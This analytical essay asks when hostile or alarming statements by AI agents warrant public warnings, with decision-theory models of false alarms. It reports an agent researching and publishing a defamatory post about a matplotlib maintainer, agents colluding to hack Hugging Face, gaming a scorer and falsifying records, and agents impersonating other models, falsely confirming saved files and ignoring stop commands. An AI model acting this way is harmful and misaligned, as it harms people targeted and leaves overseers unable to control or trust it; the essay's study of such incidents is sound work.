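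*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) released a collection of Moltbook data from 27 January to 29 March, with about 93% of the site's posts and 79% of its comments. Searching it should show whether any agent claimed to be striking on 1 March. It might not show whether the agent really was, because an agent can switch models and keep posting as usual. The owner's bills would be better evidence. Three strikers among the collection's 175,036 agents would also be far too few for a company to notice.

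The people who laughed at the strike were right if it came to nothing. But the plan had a date and a definite action, so events could have proved them wrong, whereas the claim that "it's only role-play" can't be tested this way.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, while people were arguing about whether agents on Moltbook meant what they wrote, an OpenClaw agent did some harm outside Moltbook. It targeted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands the code takes part. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh had turned it down.

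Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post called him prejudiced and insecure, accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. Willison, who wrote about the case on 12 February, noted that the agent had answered the rejection with a link to this post. The agent later apologized.

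Shambaugh had heard people say that such agents are only computers playing characters, which he called "true but irrelevant". If a man breaks into your house, he wrote, it doesn't matter whether he is a career criminal or someone trying out the lifestyle. In a follow-up, he similarly argued that even if a person had told the agent to attack him, the agent had still complied, and one person with a hundred such agents could do the same to thousands of people.

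A commenter on the follow-up disagreed, arguing that it mattered a great deal who was responsible, because if nobody asks, people can harass someone deliberately and then pass it off as a software error. This is a good objection. The damage to Shambaugh was the same either way, but who was responsible affects whether to blame the owner or retrain the model, and what to conclude about how the model will behave for a different owner.

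In this case, unlike that of the manifesto, the agent's operator came forward, though anonymously, and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched among models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator's messages to it were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* pointed out that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

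The operator also published the persona file, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The instructions include having strong opinions, supporting free speech, and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The only real rule starts with "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contains no request for malice and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

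He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He favored the first explanation partly because the rejected code, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The agent also apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble.

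These odds are reasonable, but much of the evidence comes from the operator, who had a motive to play down their own part and could have invented the file. The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It appears between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but the error affects the very point in dispute. To justify keeping the 5%, Shambaugh cited an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This misreads Li's study, in which the figure covers only accounts with enough posts to classify and includes agents that people had merely prompted.

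If the operator's account is accurate, the agent wasn't hostile to people in general. Someone was blocking its task, and it had instructions not to back down. Its threatening talk was also a poor guide to what it did next. In a second post it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned, and then it apologized. But the attack did persuade some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, especially where people had read its post but not his.

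404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case, in which an agent published several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. When agents with different tasks respond to rejection in the same way, that is a reason to look for a common cause rather than dismiss the behavior as familiar.

### Misconduct without a manifesto

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) and many others reported. The hack was far more serious than anything agents are known to have done on Moltbook, and the hacking agents' messages to one another were very different from "TOTAL PURGE".

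An AI-assisted essay published by the writer Venkatesh Rao goes through many of these messages. The agents divided up work, shared findings and adopted short commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Some of their language was dramatic. They called themselves a "collective" and pressed one another to make sacrifices for it, but they were discussing how to get credit for a task. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their effort into fooling it. A reader who searched the messages for hatred of humanity would have missed this attempt at deception.

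These messages also influenced what the agents did. In one case that Rao takes from OpenAI's account, an agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorized harm, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, which it treated as permission. Rao proposes testing whether an agent's words matter in this way by changing only the words and seeing whether its behavior changes. If the agent could have written "working on it" with the same result, its original words didn't affect what it did.

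*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) attributes the contrast with Moltbook to the presence of a task. Moltbook's agents had instructions and a place to talk, but no outside goal that required them to cooperate, and the paper suggests this is why their society looked hollow. Agents with a task worth coordinating around divided their labor and built a shared identity. Clark had raised a related question in February, when he asked whether agents would use shared sites as a scratchpad to "unlock large-scale coordination". Someone who dismissed everything about Moltbook because of the fake screenshots would have dismissed that question too.

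The July agents don't confirm Alexander's theory that pretend plotting turns into real plotting as agents improve. They were already competent and were trying to succeed at a test, and they committed serious misconduct without first playing villains or writing manifestos.

Alexander's 2024 prediction that people would shrug off scary behavior once a real AI had done it was more accurate, but so far it has only partly come true. Rao describes security specialists who regard the incident as an ordinary failure, with poorly isolated software and too many privileges. They are right that OpenAI could have prevented much of it with ordinary precautions. Other people were alarmed, including one of the outside investigators, who called it far more severe than any misalignment incident publicly documented before.

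The difference between talk and action is easier to see with the cases side by side.

| Case | What the agents wrote | What they are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| "TOTAL PURGE", January 2026 | A plan for human extinction | Nothing beyond the post |
| Agent strike, planned for 1 March 2026 | A call to stop using the companies' models for 24 hours | Nothing confirmed |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Accusations against one named person | Researched and published the attack, then apologized |
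| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Instructions and findings about a shared task | Hacked a real company |

In these four cases, the grandest language came with the least action. But these are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show that an agent with a manifesto will never act on it. A businesslike tone isn't a sign of danger either. People examined the July messages closely only because of the attack, and agents exchange practical messages about shared tasks all the time, most of them presumably harmless.

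### Two separate losses

In March 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about a broader kind of disbelief on Schneier on Security. He quoted a passage, which he called "mostly right", about what Juergen Nittner II calls the "LOL WUT Theory". First anyone can use AI to produce content, then the content becomes too good to tell from the real thing, and finally ordinary people realize that they can't trust anything online. According to the passage, their only rational response then is "bewildered disbelief".

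Several of Schneier's readers objected that people have always had to decide whom to believe, and that they can still go by the reputation of the source. In the Shambaugh case, reputation was not enough. The technology site Ars Technica, which many readers trusted, covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The mistake could be corrected because Shambaugh knew what he had written and saw that the quotations didn't match it. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error. A reader who disbelieved everything would have avoided the false quotations, but would also have ignored the attack on Shambaugh, which was real.

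General disbelief does little harm when applied to Moltbook. It does more harm when people extend it to the records a developer keeps of its own models. The developer knows which model wrote the words and can see its instructions, so the words can't be dismissed as faked, and it is easy to check whether a person prompted them. If the public has learned from Moltbook that frightening AI text is always a hoax, it may dismiss a genuine transcript.

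One loss is that people miss a true statement from an AI system because the last story about one was a prank. The loss is greater when the harm is worse and when more such statements are true. If the record survives, someone can still use it to work out what was overlooked and recognize a similar statement next time.

The other loss occurs earlier, when people assume that what AI systems write is all noise and stop collecting or reading it, which leaves no record to go back to. The investigator who was alarmed by the July incident at first had the impression that a few agents had escaped separately. The messages showed that about 1,200 agents had been in contact. Without the messages, the investigators might have kept that mistaken impression, and OpenAI might have fixed the wrong problem.

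Even harmless statements are worth keeping, because they show how often harmless agents make threats. Without that rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the next threat. Zhang and colleagues could count Moltbook's anti-human posts only because someone had saved them, including the silly ones.

A company can also lose this information by training its models to stop saying alarming things. Alexander thought someone at an AI company would probably get scared and either cut off OpenClaw's access or retrain Claude not to play such games, but he hoped they wouldn't. If AI systems are going to behave strangely, he preferred to see it while they were "silly lobster-Redditors" that people could easily shut down. Retraining might remove a bad disposition or only stop the model from expressing it, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which had happened.

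Reading everything AI systems say is only a partial answer, because there is too much of it. The July investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and gave much of the reading to other AI agents. According to Rao, they found that these readers would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agents they were studying. Some of the July agents had also falsified records of their own actions, so investigators need other evidence to check those records against.

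Often the operator simply hasn't read what the agent wrote. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to keep a blog so the operator could follow its work without getting messages from it. By the operator's account, the agent posted its attack on Shambaugh there before the operator had read it.

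## When raising an alarm is worth the risk of being wrong

Whether to share a hostile post as a warning depends on how likely the danger is to be real, how much harm a false alarm would do, and how much harm a true one would prevent. For example, a 2% chance of a gas leak is enough reason to leave the house, even though the same chance of rain wouldn't justify cancelling a picnic. Nobody has measured either kind of harm for AI agents, so the calculations here are only illustrations, but they show which unknowns matter most.

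### The basic rule

Signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on ambiguous evidence, has a simple rule for warnings. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and B the loss that people avoid if the alarm is true and they heed it. A warning gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worth giving when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

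p > C / (C + B)

If a true alarm saves 99 times as much as a false one costs, the threshold is 1%.

Doctors can use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though they haven't widely adopted it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the classic version, in which treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H, which corresponds to C, is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. They also weight the harm by how much the patient minds it. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore reasonably make different choices, whether they are considering a treatment or a screenshot.

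Raising an alarm can be worthwhile even when the danger is very unlikely. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If it runs from noises right at that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes will be unnecessary but still sensible. Nesse uses this to explain why healthy bodies produce so much needless anxiety and coughing.

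This rule doesn't account for how a false alarm affects later warnings. An animal that mistakes the wind for a predator can run just as fast the next day, but a campaigner's warning works only if other people respond, and they may respond less after a false alarm. By the rule alone, people worried about Moltbook should have shared almost everything, since sharing a screenshot takes seconds and a hostile agent might hold its owner's passwords.

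### Counting the cost to later warnings

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the losses in the fable. Six villagers who leave work for an hour at $10 each lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

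Roulston and Smith allowed for villagers like these by assuming that people respond more readily to a forecaster who warns only when the probability is high. In their simplest case, a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% of people to act, and one who warns at 60% gets 60%. If protection is very cheap and forecasts of every probability are equally common, this assumption raises the best threshold from almost zero to about 58%. The UK's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

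Raising the threshold doesn't always help much. It reduced the expected cost by less than 5% when high-probability forecasts were rare and people had little patience with false alarms, because such people acted only on near-certain forecasts.

This model suits a forecaster who issues warnings year after year. Someone deciding about one hostile post needs a version for a single warning, with four more quantities:

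- L is the loss that a heeded warning averts if the present danger is real.
- q is the chance that somebody will need to raise a true alarm later.
- L′ is the loss at stake then.
- d is the fraction of listeners' responsiveness that one false alarm destroys. If d is 5%, a later warning that would have moved 100 people moves 95.

A warning now helps only if the danger is real, so its expected benefit is p × L. It does harm if the danger isn't real, which has probability 1 − p. That harm appears only if a true alarm comes later, and it then amounts to a fraction d of the loss L′. The expected harm is therefore (1 − p) × q × d × L′. The benefit is greater than the harm when

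p / (1 − p) > q × d × L′ / L

This is the basic rule again, with q × d × L′ as the harm from a false alarm. It leaves out immediate harms such as fear and wasted time, which would raise the threshold a little. If only a third of the public listens to warnings, L and L′ shrink in the same proportion and the threshold stays the same.

Suppose that p is 2%, about the same as in the worked example of the manifesto, and that q is 0.5. The odds on the left-hand side are then 2 to 98, or about 0.020. If the later danger is as large as the present one, the right-hand side is 0.025 when d is 5% and 0.005 when d is 1%, so the warning is worth giving only in the second case. If the later danger is 100 times as large, the right-hand side rises to 2.5 or 0.5, both far above 0.020, and the warning isn't worth giving in either case.

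| Size of the later danger | Probability needed if d = 1% | Probability needed if d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the present one | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 10 times as large | 5% | 20% |
| 100 times as large | 33% | 71% |

### Weak agents now, stronger agents later

The bottom row is probably closest to how cautious people saw Moltbook. Its agents struggled with long tasks, and Alexander thought people could easily shut them down. A true warning about one of them might have protected its owner's bank balance, while a true warning about a much more capable agent might protect far more. Raising an alarm about a weak agent therefore has little potential benefit, and it uses up trust if the alarm is false.

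Taken too far, this reasoning would stop people from ever raising an alarm. If AI systems keep improving, each year's agents will look weak beside the next year's, and L′ will always be larger than L. Someone who required a 71% probability every year before speaking up would fail to warn about many real dangers.

The model also treats the present danger and the later one as unrelated, but they might have the same cause. If a hostile post came from a disposition in a widely used AI model, a warning that people heeded could lead the developer to correct the problem before building a stronger model. Suppose such a warning has a 10% chance of averting a later disaster of size L′ that nobody would otherwise have prevented. If L′ is 100 times L, this adds 10L to the benefit, and the threshold at d = 5% falls from 71% to about 19%.

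Holding off on an alarm makes more sense when the danger lies in one owner's setup than when it might lie in a model that thousands of agents share, though a screenshot rarely shows which is the case.

### How much depends on d

If the alarm has a 2% chance of being right and the present and later dangers are equally large, raising it is worth the risk only if d, the share of listeners a false alarm would lose, is below about 4%. If the later danger is 100 times as large, the limit falls to about 0.04%, or roughly one listener in 2,450.

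Nobody knows d nearly that precisely, and studies of tornado warnings disagree on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. Roulston and Smith call the relationship between false alarms and compliance "poorly understood". They add that people watch their neighbors when deciding whether to evacuate, so a few who stop responding could influence many others.

A single false alarm may do very little damage if somebody explains it. Mackie (2023), in a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. If the public understands why the alarm was false, the response to the next warning usually doesn't fall. By this reasoning, a campaigner who shares a doubtful post and promptly corrects it would do less damage than one who lets the story fade.

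Much of the disagreement over Moltbook can be described as a disagreement about how long listeners remember false alarms, and neither side has the evidence to prove the other wrong. Two people who both put the chance of a hostile agent at 2% can disagree about whether to share a screenshot of a hostile post, because one thinks listeners will forget a false alarm and the other thinks they will remember it for years.

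### The cost of a mistaken dismissal

A third option, besides warning people and staying silent, is to reassure them. Many commentators on Moltbook announced that there was nothing to worry about. If they are right, their reassurance spares people some needless fear, but if they are wrong, it may discourage people from investigating a real danger.

The basic rule also applies to dismissing a danger. If a mistaken dismissal loses 100 times as much as a correct one saves, dismissal is worthwhile only when the chance that the danger is real is below about 1%. A 2% chance would be too high for an outright dismissal but, with equal stakes and d at 5%, too low for an unqualified alarm.

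Nesse gives a medical example of the same mistake. Doctors can usually suppress a cough safely because most coughing is stronger than it needs to be, but suppressing it too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

People may also follow a dismissal more readily than a warning. When Bolton and Katok gave players firm advice to do what they would have done anyway, players took it 86% or 87% of the time, depending on the cost of protection. They took firm advice to do something different only 62% or 68% of the time. Wrong forecasts also made players less likely to follow later advice to change what they were doing, but no less likely to follow advice to keep doing it. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people who wrongly dismiss a danger lose less influence than people who wrongly warn of one, and so have less reason to be careful.

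Kahn shows how to dismiss a story and still take related risks seriously. He argued that agents on Moltbook asked for private channels because such requests are common in science fiction and on Reddit, and that their models weren't learning anything from what they did on the site. He also warned that the agents could do real damage without meaning to. After speaking to Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind Facebook's 2017 chatbots, he added that agents that learned continuously by trial and error might well develop private ways of communicating. This tells readers what kind of change in AI would make his reassurance out of date.

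### Staged examples as a wake-up call

An alarming story can draw useful attention even if it isn't true. Alexander and Mowshowitz both welcomed Moltbook partly for this reason. Mowshowitz thought it would wake people up without doing much harm, because most of the damage would fall on owners who had knowingly taken a foolish risk. Alexander compared his attitude to that of Marxists who wanted to speed up capitalism so that everyone would notice its contradictions sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune that the site was "a wake-up call in many ways".

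In the model, attention is an extra benefit that a warning brings whether or not the danger is real. It could easily be enough to justify a warning in a close case. With p at 2%, d at 5% and equal stakes, the expected harm of warning is 0.0245L and the expected benefit is 0.02L, so attention worth half a percent of L would justify the warning. But if the later danger is 100 times as large as the present one, the expected harm is 2.45L, and the attention would have to be worth more than twice as much as stopping the present danger.

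The attention also has to last after people learn that the example was staged. Mowshowitz quoted a reader who had gone from thinking of AI as "a potential threat worth monitoring" to "dear God, what have we done?" The reader was frightened because the agents seemed so human and appeared to be examining their own minds unprompted. The claim that they acted unprompted was the most doubtful part of the story, so someone alarmed for that reason could reasonably calm down after learning how many owners had asked for something provocative.

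There is also a moral objection to sharing a story as real while believing it is staged. A campaigner who does this is using a reason they know to be bad, so listeners never get a fair chance to judge the conclusion, even if it is correct. The objection would hold even if the tactic drew useful attention.

Fire drills are staged, but people don't call them lies because those taking part know it is a drill, or find out within minutes from whoever organized it. An AI safety campaigner can be equally open about a story by saying that it is probably staged and explaining which part of it could really happen.

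Alexander and Mowshowitz mostly met this standard, since both told readers that people had probably engineered some of the famous incidents. PauseAI's statement is harder to defend because it presented the lock-out as fact. PauseAI may have believed the story, which would make the statement careless rather than deceptive.

Knowingly using a fake is probably bad strategy as well. Listeners who discover the fake have more reason to distrust the campaigner than after an honest mistake. If that doubled d to 10%, the expected harm in the equal-stakes case would rise to 0.049L, well over twice the expected benefit.

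### Reports that state their own uncertainty

Someone who sees a worrying post can also publish a graded report, saying what is known, how well anyone has checked it and what evidence would settle it. For the lock-out, it might have read: "An owner says his agent locked him out of his accounts. Nobody has confirmed this. The computer's login records would settle it." The Center for AI Safety used the word "allegedly" to tell readers that the story was unconfirmed, but didn't tell them what evidence to ask for.

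A graded report makes a false alarm less harmful because it is still accurate if the story turns out to be a prank. It also makes missing a real danger less likely than silence does, because people who can investigate hear about it. The owner might also publish the records.

Suppose a graded report achieves half the benefit of a flat alarm and does a tenth of the damage to trust. The odds needed to justify it are then a fifth as high. With equal stakes and d at 5%, the threshold falls from 2.4% to 0.5%, so a 2% chance justifies the report. If the later danger is 100 times as large, the threshold falls from 71% to 33%, and a 2% chance doesn't justify even a graded report to the general public. It might still justify a private message to the model's developer, which would risk the trust of very few people.

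The experiments give some support to these guesses. When changing course was the right choice, Bolton and Katok's players did so 88% or 94% of the time if they saw only the probability, and 62% or 68% of the time if they got only firm advice. A rough conversion of the statistical estimates suggests that each wrong forecast reduced players' willingness to change course by about 4% when they had only firm advice, and by about 1% when they could see the probability. These figures happen to be close to the two values of d in the table. But they come from a game played for tokens, and the wrong forecasts include missed losses as well as false alarms.

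A graded report also suits an audience whose members have different things at stake. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives only a flat warning has to guess how burdensome protection is for the listeners and how well they tolerate false alarms. If the forecaster gives a probability, listeners can decide for themselves. An owner whose agent can reach a bank account might disconnect the agent for a weekend over a 2% chance of trouble, while a lawmaker would want a much higher probability before drafting a bill.

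Unlike a weather forecaster, someone reporting on Moltbook usually has no reliable probability to give. They can call a claim "unverified", but that is vaguer than "2%", and nobody seems to have tested whether it protects trust as well as a number does.

### When headlines drop the qualification

Many people hear about a warning only through someone else's summary. Health researchers have studied whether news stories keep the caution in press releases, and their results are encouraging about coverage but less so about caveats.

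*Claims of causality in health news* (2019) reports a trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly selected some releases to receive more cautious wording, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, or both. Neither change noticeably reduced the chance of news coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, had also found no loss of coverage for releases with caveats in a sample of 996 earlier releases. These results are somewhat reassuring for campaigners who fear that journalists will ignore a careful warning, though coverage of hostile AI may depend more on drama than coverage of health research does.

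But when a press release in the trial contained a caveat, only about 20% of the resulting news stories included one. News stories kept caution from the headline more often. For observational studies, which can't easily prove causation, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Press offices could reject the suggested changes, so these figures compare the releases they actually sent out and are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

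The Center for AI Safety expressed doubts in its newsletter about who wrote the posts, but not in the headline. The writer Claire Berlinski shared the newsletter with a note that mentioned none of these doubts and called the events "exactly, but exactly, what the most alarmist of the doomers predicted".

If listeners hold the original source responsible for what they heard second-hand, a graded report loses most of its advantage. Suppose only one listener in five hears the qualification and the other four hear a flat alarm. In the equal-stakes case, the average damage to trust rises from 0.5% to 4.1%, and the threshold goes back up to about 2.2%, so a 2% chance is no longer enough to justify raising the alarm.

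Putting doubt in a headline helps only if the doubt is hard to remove. Live Science put its doubt in a separate clause at the end of the headline, and Kahn quoted the headline without that clause. The doubt in "Owner says agent locked him out" would be harder to remove, because anyone who cut "owner says" would have to rewrite the claim.

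## What evidence should turn an agent's statement into a warning sign

A warning sign is an observation strong enough to justify telling others that a system may be dangerous. Whoever writes the headline "Owner says agent locked him out" first has to decide whether the story deserves a headline, and what evidence would justify leaving out "owner says". Hardly anything on Moltbook was strong enough by itself to be a warning sign. A hostile post needs other evidence alongside it, and several people have proposed some of what that evidence should be.

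### Real causes and real effects

Alexander's idea of looking at causes and effects outside the forum gives two tests. A statement has a real cause if it reflects the agent's actual situation, and a real effect if it changes what the agent does elsewhere. Some agents on Moltbook were founding religions, and Alexander imagined a religion that forbade using tools on the Sabbath. If the rule had a real effect, programmers would find their agents refusing to run anything one day a week.

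Most of the posts Alexander examined didn't do well. One agent thanked another for a tip and wrote that it "used to spend weeks debating" how to design software. Alexander almost believed it, but agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks. But at least one agent seems to have been paid a dollar in cryptocurrency for writing a product review, which is a real effect, though not an alarming one.

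These tests separate talk from behavior, but they don't show who is responsible for the behavior. If an owner had written the Sabbath rule into the persona file, the agent would still stop work on the same day. Alexander also noted that when people tell their agents exactly what to do, the result is "just order execution". The tests also don't show how often an agent does something or whether another agent would do the same. Finding that out requires running controlled comparisons and counting the results.

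### What went wrong with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence of real language. But nobody had worked out how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange.

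Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found similar faults in the scheming research. They criticized it for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models as though they had beliefs and desires.

In one anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story to a London audience in July 2025, about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. "This has already happened", he said, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026). It had happened in a test,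 in which researchers told the chatbot it would be replaced.

To show what a control would add, Summerfield and colleagues imagined a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. The model might waver between the two, and nobody would worry. If a model told both to finish a task and to shut itself down wavers in the same way, it may simply be bad at handling contradictory orders.

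A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized experiments welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need controls. But he defended anecdotes as proof that something can happen, and said one exception is enough when testers are trying to disprove a developer's claim that its model always behaves well. He also rejected the complaint about mental language, arguing that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what a character wants, especially when that character is the default assistant most people use.

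He is right about anecdotes, as long as people use them only to show that something is possible. The argument over mental language matters less for a public warning, because a writer can report the behavior first and interpret it later. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but still treats three cases of agents escaping their test environments as major incidents.

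Summerfield and colleagues also considered the objection that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They replied that judging evidence by how much is at stake leads to groupthink, and that work that isn't credible harms the whole field. They offered no evidence for the second claim, which repeats the disputed cry-wolf argument. But their main point fits the decision rule for warnings, which treats the probability of danger separately from the harm of being wrong, so high stakes can justify acting on a 2% chance of danger but don't raise that chance.

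### The evidence to ask for

Nobody seems to have published a standard for judging what AI agents write in public. Most of one could come from Alexander's tests and from the controls, counts and advance predictions that Summerfield and colleagues recommend. Adding provenance and using the combined standard as a test for public warnings is a new proposal that nobody has tried.

**Provenance** comes first because the other evidence is hard to interpret without it. An investigator needs the original post, the name of the model, the persona file with its past versions, and the owner's messages to the agent. These may not be enough. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes hidden instructions that an agent reads in one post, stores, and follows only later. Alexander suspected a more innocent cause when eudaemon_0 kept returning to an Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off: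 a messaging app was keeping another agent's words in eudaemon_0's prompt. An honest owner with a harmless persona file might therefore not know why the agent wrote something, so the investigator also needs a record of what the agent had read.

An agent's statement is less likely to be a stock line from science fiction if a real event prompted it. If an agent writes that its owner plans to delete it tonight, the owner's messages should show whether there was such a plan and whether the agent could have known about it.

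Moltbook lacked a control that tested for **recurrence under neutral instructions**. A researcher can take the same model, remove the persona file, give it an ordinary task and see whether the hostility returns. If 300 independent runs produce no hostile message, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one hostile message in 300 runs about 95% of the time. Keeping the test neutral takes some care, because OpenClaw's starter persona file already tells the agent to have opinions, and a forum full of agents discussing their human owners is itself a strong hint.

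**The rate of hostile messages** shows whether the behavior is common. Three hostile messages in 20 runs would be a serious finding, while three in 200,000 posts by agents with unknown instructions would be hard to distinguish from jokes. The denominator should also fit the claim, so someone warning about agents needs to count agents rather than posts, since a single operator can publish the same message thousands of times.

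Checking whether hostility **persists across contexts and models** helps locate its cause. If a model is hostile both when playing a pirate and when sorting invoices, the cause is probably the model itself. If five different models become hostile on one forum and nowhere else, the cause is more likely the forum's instructions, or perhaps stories that all five models were trained on. Either result could justify a warning, mainly to the model's developer in the first case and to whoever runs the forum in the second.

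**A link to action** means that the statement had a real effect, in Alexander's sense, and that the effect was dangerous. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method for assessing threats and proposes seven indicators that AI may be escaping human control. It defines the scheming indicator as covertly pursuing misaligned goals "while maintaining appearances of alignment". "TOTAL PURGE" was openly hostile, so it doesn't fit that definition. To connect a statement with an action, the investigator should check that the statement came first and that the agent behaves differently without it.

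Stating in advance what would count for and against the danger stops people from reinterpreting whatever they find. Alexander did this when he wrote that even a small agent strike on 1 March would change his mind about Moltbook. For the lock-out, a campaigner could have written beforehand that a password change made from the agent's session would confirm the story and one made from the owner's phone would refute it.

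One well-documented act is enough to warn people that agents can act that way, and the critics' opponent defended using anecdotes for this purpose. A claim that a model has a hostile disposition needs much more evidence, including tests with neutral instructions, a measured rate of hostile behavior, and results from several contexts.

### Whether incident reports count words

People who record AI incidents mostly look for conduct when deciding what to include. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody intended, usually by working around a restriction. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Although the tip was only words, sending it was conduct because it gave the police false information,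 and a post saying that Claude disliked the police would not have been conduct in that sense.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires actual harm: death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception could qualify even if nobody is hurt, but a manifesto on a public forum wouldn't, because posting it doesn't deceive the developer or get around its controls.

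The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, grades reports from the public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The Observatory searches X for posts that mention AI and possible misbehavior, with an image or a link to a chat. One language model discards most of these, and a second, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that is more plausible than an ordinary one.

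The strict scoring instructions would have helped on Moltbook. A report without a transcript should get 0, a well-documented minor incident should outscore a dramatic claim without evidence, and the grader should ignore how alarmed the user sounds. Jokes, advertising, deliberate misuse and extended role-play about sentience or "breaking free" don't count. The manifesto would probably score 0 or 1.

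A statement can still score high if it deceives someone. In one incident, an agent couldn't start Claude Opus as its user had asked, so it pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In another, a coding assistant twice confirmed that it had saved files when it hadn't. Anthropic's account, SB 53 and the Observatory therefore agree that a statement can count as a warning sign when it does something, such as mislead a person or file a report, but that an announcement of hostile intentions doesn't count by itself.

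Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 separate incidents in about 3.4 million posts made between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Merging duplicates greatly reduced the count for viral stories. For example, 112 posts were about a single OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's emails and ignored her commands to stop.

The 698 incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations went normally. The count is also reliable only if the grader very rarely passed ordinary posts. It scored 183,420 posts and passed 895, before posts were merged into incidents. If it wrongly passed one ordinary post in 400, mistakes would make up about half of the 895. The researchers tested it on only 52 posts, far too few to detect an error that rare. On those posts, it agreed with the average of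 two people's scores slightly better than the two people agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that comparison favors the grader, because an average of two people's scores is less erratic than either person's own.

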